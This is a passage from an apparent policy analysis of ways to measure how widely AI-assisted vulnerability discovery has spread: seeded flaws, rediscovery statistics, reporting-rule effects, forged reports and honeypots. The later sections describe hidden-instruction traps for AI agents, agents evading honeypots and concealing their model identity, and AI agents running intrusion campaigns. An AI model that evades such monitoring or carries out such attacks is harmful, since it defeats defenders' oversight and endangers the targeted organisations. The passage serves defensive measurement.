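An analyst can avoid some of these problems by counting the finders of flaws whose difficulty is already known. The idea comes from Harlan Mills, who worked at IBM and proposed in 1972 that one member of a test team should deliberately insert errors into a program for the others to find. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, gives the formula. If the team finds s of the S planted errors and n of the program's own, the program had about

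N = S × n / s

errors of its own. For example, a team that finds 70 of 100 planted errors and 140 others has probably missed about 60 of an original 200.

Mills planted errors to estimate how many errors there were, but planted errors also measure the team's chance of finding one, p, which is 70%. To count finders, an analyst could plant flaws of varying difficulty after testing each one on known AI systems. Suppose every current model finds an easy flaw 90% of the time, while only models as strong as Mythos Preview can find a hard one, and succeed 30% of the time. If 60 unconnected people report the easy flaw in a year and six report the hard one, then about 67 people were searching, and about 20 of them had a model that strong. With only six reports, chance alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 7 to 44 rather than 20. The analyst would also have to assume that strangers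 use their models about as well as the testers did.

Making such flaws is practical. In *GraftyVul*, Ram, Horner and colleagues (2026) used five cooperating AI agents to copy the mechanisms of real vulnerabilities into working open-source programs. They hid a secret value in each program and accepted a planted flaw only if an exploit could read or change the secret in the altered version but failed on the original. This produced 212 exploitable programs in five languages.

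Grading planted flaws by difficulty is harder than making them. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an experiment in which researchers used 17 independently written programs that did the same job to make 408 versions, each with one planted error. They could make errors as hard to find as they liked, but errors of the same type still differed in difficulty, so an analyst would have to test each flaw separately. Some planted errors corrected an existing one. Andrews (2005) found that errors planted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones, and *SWE-Test* (2026) states that artificial flaws rarely match the structure and depth of real defects.

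The most serious objection to planting a flaw in software people use is that it exposes all the software's users to attack. Whoever planted the flaw would learn how many people could find it partly by letting some of them exploit it. Planting it in a copy nobody uses avoids this risk, but few attackers would search there, and anyone with the original program could compare the two and see the change immediately. Models may recognise planted flaws even without the original. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) mentions sudden changes in coding style as one possible clue.

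Flaws under embargo could be a safer substitute. They are real flaws that maintainers already know about, so nobody has to add anything to the software. A maintainer could run several known models on each flaw to grade its difficulty, then count how many other people report it before the fix comes out. Embargoes are short, so the counts would be small, and no one should delay a fix to collect more reports. Both methods also miss people who find a flaw and tell nobody.

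### From one third to a number of people

The only field estimate from 2026 is Bagnall's impression that about a third of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once. Using it to estimate how widely the capability has spread requires three assumptions.

One is p. In most laboratory tests where nobody told the model where to look, one run found between about 5% and 50% of the flaws. Someone who scans only a tenth of the code would find about a tenth as many, so a reasonable range for p is 0.5% to 50%. Another is how much the flaws differ in how hard they are to find. They could all be equally hard, or they could vary as in the earlier example, where half of them had less than half the average number of finders. The last is how many finders keep quiet, which could be none, or nine for every one who reports.

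| Assumptions | p = 50% | p = 5% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal difficulty, everyone reports | 2 | 16 | 153 |
| Unequal difficulty, everyone reports | 2 | 7 | 74 |
| Unequal difficulty, one finder in ten reports | 20 | 74 | 740 |
| Equal difficulty, one finder in ten reports | 20 | 160 | 1,530 |

(Two is the minimum for any rediscovery, so unequal difficulty can't lower the first column.)

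The estimates run from 2 people to about 1,500. The ends of that range are less plausible than the middle, because the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If Bagnall's third could be anything from a quarter to a half, and the four uncertainties are independent, combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a middle estimate of about 34 people and a range of roughly 2 to 470. Measuring the p of Samba's actual searchers to within a factor of two either way would narrow this to about 8 to 140. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the finders who keep quiet.

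Even a perfect answer would count only the people who searched Samba, not everyone who could have.

### Looking for a change instead

The same records are more useful for detecting change, because many of the unknowns cancel. Suppose a group of projects receives reports of 200 flaws in the six months before a new AI model comes out, and 20 of those flaws get a second report within 30 days. In the next six months, 40 of 200 do. The rediscovery rate has risen from 10% to 20%, and the average number of finders per flaw from 0.21 to 0.43.

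Allowing only for chance, the true increase is by a factor of between about 1.2 and 3.5. This range is far narrower than 2 to 470, and it doesn't depend on knowing p. The ratio stays the same even if nine in ten finders keep quiet in both periods. Unequal difficulty would change the estimated increase only from a factor of 2.1 to 2.3, although it would cut the estimated number of finders in each period by more than half.

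A jump like this is good evidence that the new model made flaws easier to find, if people searched as much as before and the reporting rules stayed the same. But a release can also attract new searchers or prompt existing ones to spend more. The analyst could check for this by counting distinct reporters and asking how many runs they paid for. The analyst could also test the new model on the flaws reported in both periods. If rediscovery rose among flaws the model can find and stayed flat among the rest, the model would be the likely cause.

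If the developer had restricted the model to a few partners, a jump in rediscoveries among people without access would be more worrying, because it would suggest that they had something comparable or that somebody had leaked the original.

### When the reporting rules change

The Linux kernel's rule that AI-found flaws be treated as public, which Tarreau (2026) proposed on 8 May in *Documentation*, would break any such series. Finders can now check for an existing report before writing their own, and those who see one and say nothing have still rediscovered the flaw but would not be counted.

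For example, if a third of the flaws found have more than one finder, and three quarters of the later finders now see the earlier report and don't file their own, the recorded rate falls from 33% to 10%. An analyst who didn't know about the new rule would conclude that the average number of finders per flaw had fallen by nearly three quarters.

Other changes affect the count too. A patch that Tarreau wrote the next day ended the requirement to copy the kernel's security team into every report. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, reporters now have to do so only when they are writing to one or two people, for their first few reports, or when they need help. The private list will therefore receive fewer reports even if people find just as many flaws. Reporters are also told to check that a flaw still exists in a recent version, because many reports concern flaws that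 developers have already fixed. This check saves maintainers' time but removes late rediscoveries from the record. Publishing the first report can also lead others to the flaw, even though finders are asked to keep the program that triggers it private.

The kernel's developers could keep counting rediscoveries by letting people add a short note to an existing report, saying that they found the same flaw, when they found it, and which model they used. They could also apply the old and new rules to different parts of the kernel at the same time for a few months, to measure how much the rule change alone affects the rediscovery rate.

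Bounty programmes have also changed their rules, mostly to discourage bad AI-written reports. Oyama and colleagues list several examples. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until a report earns a payment, Cantina takes a deposit that it keeps if the report is spam, and GitHub began to require a working demonstration in May 2026. Node.js blocks newcomers who have no track record. Such rules can exclude valid reports too. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys but received no bounty because the reviewers wanted proof that would have required an actual attack.

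Oyama and colleagues model a race between expert bug hunters and ten attackers to find severe flaws. A hunter joins only if the expected reward covers the cost of participating. When that cost rises by about a third, the number of hunters falls from 25.8 to 8.8. The attackers don't submit reports, so all ten remain. Each remaining hunter has fewer rivals, searches harder and has a 2.3% chance of finding a given flaw first, up from 1.7%. But the hunters' total effort falls by a factor of 2.5, and attackers find severe flaws first about 41% more often.

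If the average number of finders per flaw fell in proportion to the hunters' effort, a rediscovery rate of one third would drop to about 14%. The capability would look rarer just as attackers were doing better. The model's numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out the spam the rules are meant to stop, so it shows the direction of the error but not its likely size. Oyama and colleagues also calculate that a company would need to observe about 13 reports to detect the fall in reporting, but about 112 breaches to detect the attackers' gains.

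### Deliberate manipulation

Once a rediscovery rate influences decisions about export controls or access to models, some people will have reasons to manipulate it. A company that wants to release a restricted model could submit the same flaws under several names to make the capability look common. Bounty hunters may do the same to collect extra shares of a reward where a programme splits it among everyone who reports the same flaw.

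False duplicates distort the rediscovery rate most when real ones are rare. If people have rediscovered 50 of 1,000 flaws, 50 forged second reports double the rate from 5% to 10%. If they have rediscovered a third of the flaws, the same forgeries raise the rate only from 33% to 38%. Forgery did even more damage than duplication in Theodoro's logs. When one line in twenty was forged in all three logs, none of the intervals contained the true count.

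A private tracker gives some protection against forged rediscoveries, because a person can forge a second report only of a flaw they already know about. Public reports remove that protection. Finders could instead publish a hash of each finding when they make it, as Anthropic has done, but that would not prove that two hashes came from different people.

A usable measurement would need to check identities, not just internet addresses. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* describes traffic that used the names of AI companies' web crawlers but came from 824 addresses on 795 networks, with none of the addresses in the companies' published ranges. The addresses could belong to one operator or to hundreds.

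A government can make its capability look rarer than it is just by not disclosing it. Better record-keeping wouldn't reveal its silence, so an analyst also needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reports.

### Other ways to measure spread

Tests of downloadable models show what anyone with enough computing power could do, including people who have never attacked anything. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) cites a result in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3, running inside Anthropic's Claude Code tool, reproduced 84.5% of the real vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering a new one, but the result sets a minimum for what a determined group could do without any company's permission. It doesn't show how many groups are trying, or what states and companies have built in secret.

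AI companies' reports on misuse identify people who are attempting it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude Code against around thirty organisations, with AI agents doing 80% to 90% of the work. A company that hosts a model can see its users' instructions, so it has better evidence of what they intend than anyone who sees only the resulting attack. But it can no longer see their instructions once they switch to another company's model or download one.

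Honeypots, decoy systems that record whoever attacks them, can detect attackers regardless of where their model runs. Palisade Research set one up to catch AI agents. It hid instructions that an AI agent might obey but an ordinary attack program would ignore, then checked whether the reply came at the speed of a language model. *Hunting for AI Hackers* reports about 7.6 million interactions in the first three months, with seven possible AI agents and one confirmed. By December 2025, Palisade's *LLM Agent Honeypot* had recorded 16.6 million interactions, with 14 possible agents and three confirmed.

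Those counts could easily be too low, since developers now train models to ignore hidden instructions. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, designed traps that don't rely on the agent obeying such instructions. In one, an agent has to name its model and write a short justification for each request to get a set of passwords. The trap also holds one request open to measure how long the agent's software waits. If the agent names no plausible model, a classifier compares its writing with samples from known models.

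In tests with 15 models, the method identified the right one about 90% of the time. A separate test with four candidate harnesses (the software around the model) identified the right one in 92% of runs. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still helped to identify them. Identifying agents this way could supply the record of model and tool that bug trackers lack, even for attackers who would never report anything. But the writing classifier always picks the closest match among known models, so it would mislabel a secret model that no defender has samples of.

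Attackers can also learn to avoid honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions included clues about them, compared with 19% without the clues. Most honeypots contain weaknesses that are already known or easy to guess, so an attack on one shows that somebody is using an AI agent, but not that the agent can find a new flaw.

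A honeypot's detection probability is easier to measure than a stranger's p, because its owner can attack it. The security company Tracebit did this with ARTEX, an AI attack platform that criminals have adopted. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that all 59 test runs touched at least one of its decoys. If the true chance were below 95%, this would happen less than one time in 20. Tracebit, which sells decoys, tested a cloud system that contained them, so the result doesn't show how often attackers who go elsewhere would be detected.

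Long observation can also connect attacks to one operator. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes an AI-run campaign on 31 August 2026 against PaperCut, a print-management program. The company's decoys had been recording attacks on several other products from the same address since early July. A bug tracker would not have recorded any of these attacks.

Sometimes an analyst can count installations directly. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and publicly reachable. One group may run many copies, some users may be legitimate testers, and a careful operator would hide the system from such a search. The count also covers only one tool, which other people have already begun to modify. But counting requires no estimate of p or assumption about who reports, and repeating the search six months later would show whether the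 number of visible copies had grown.
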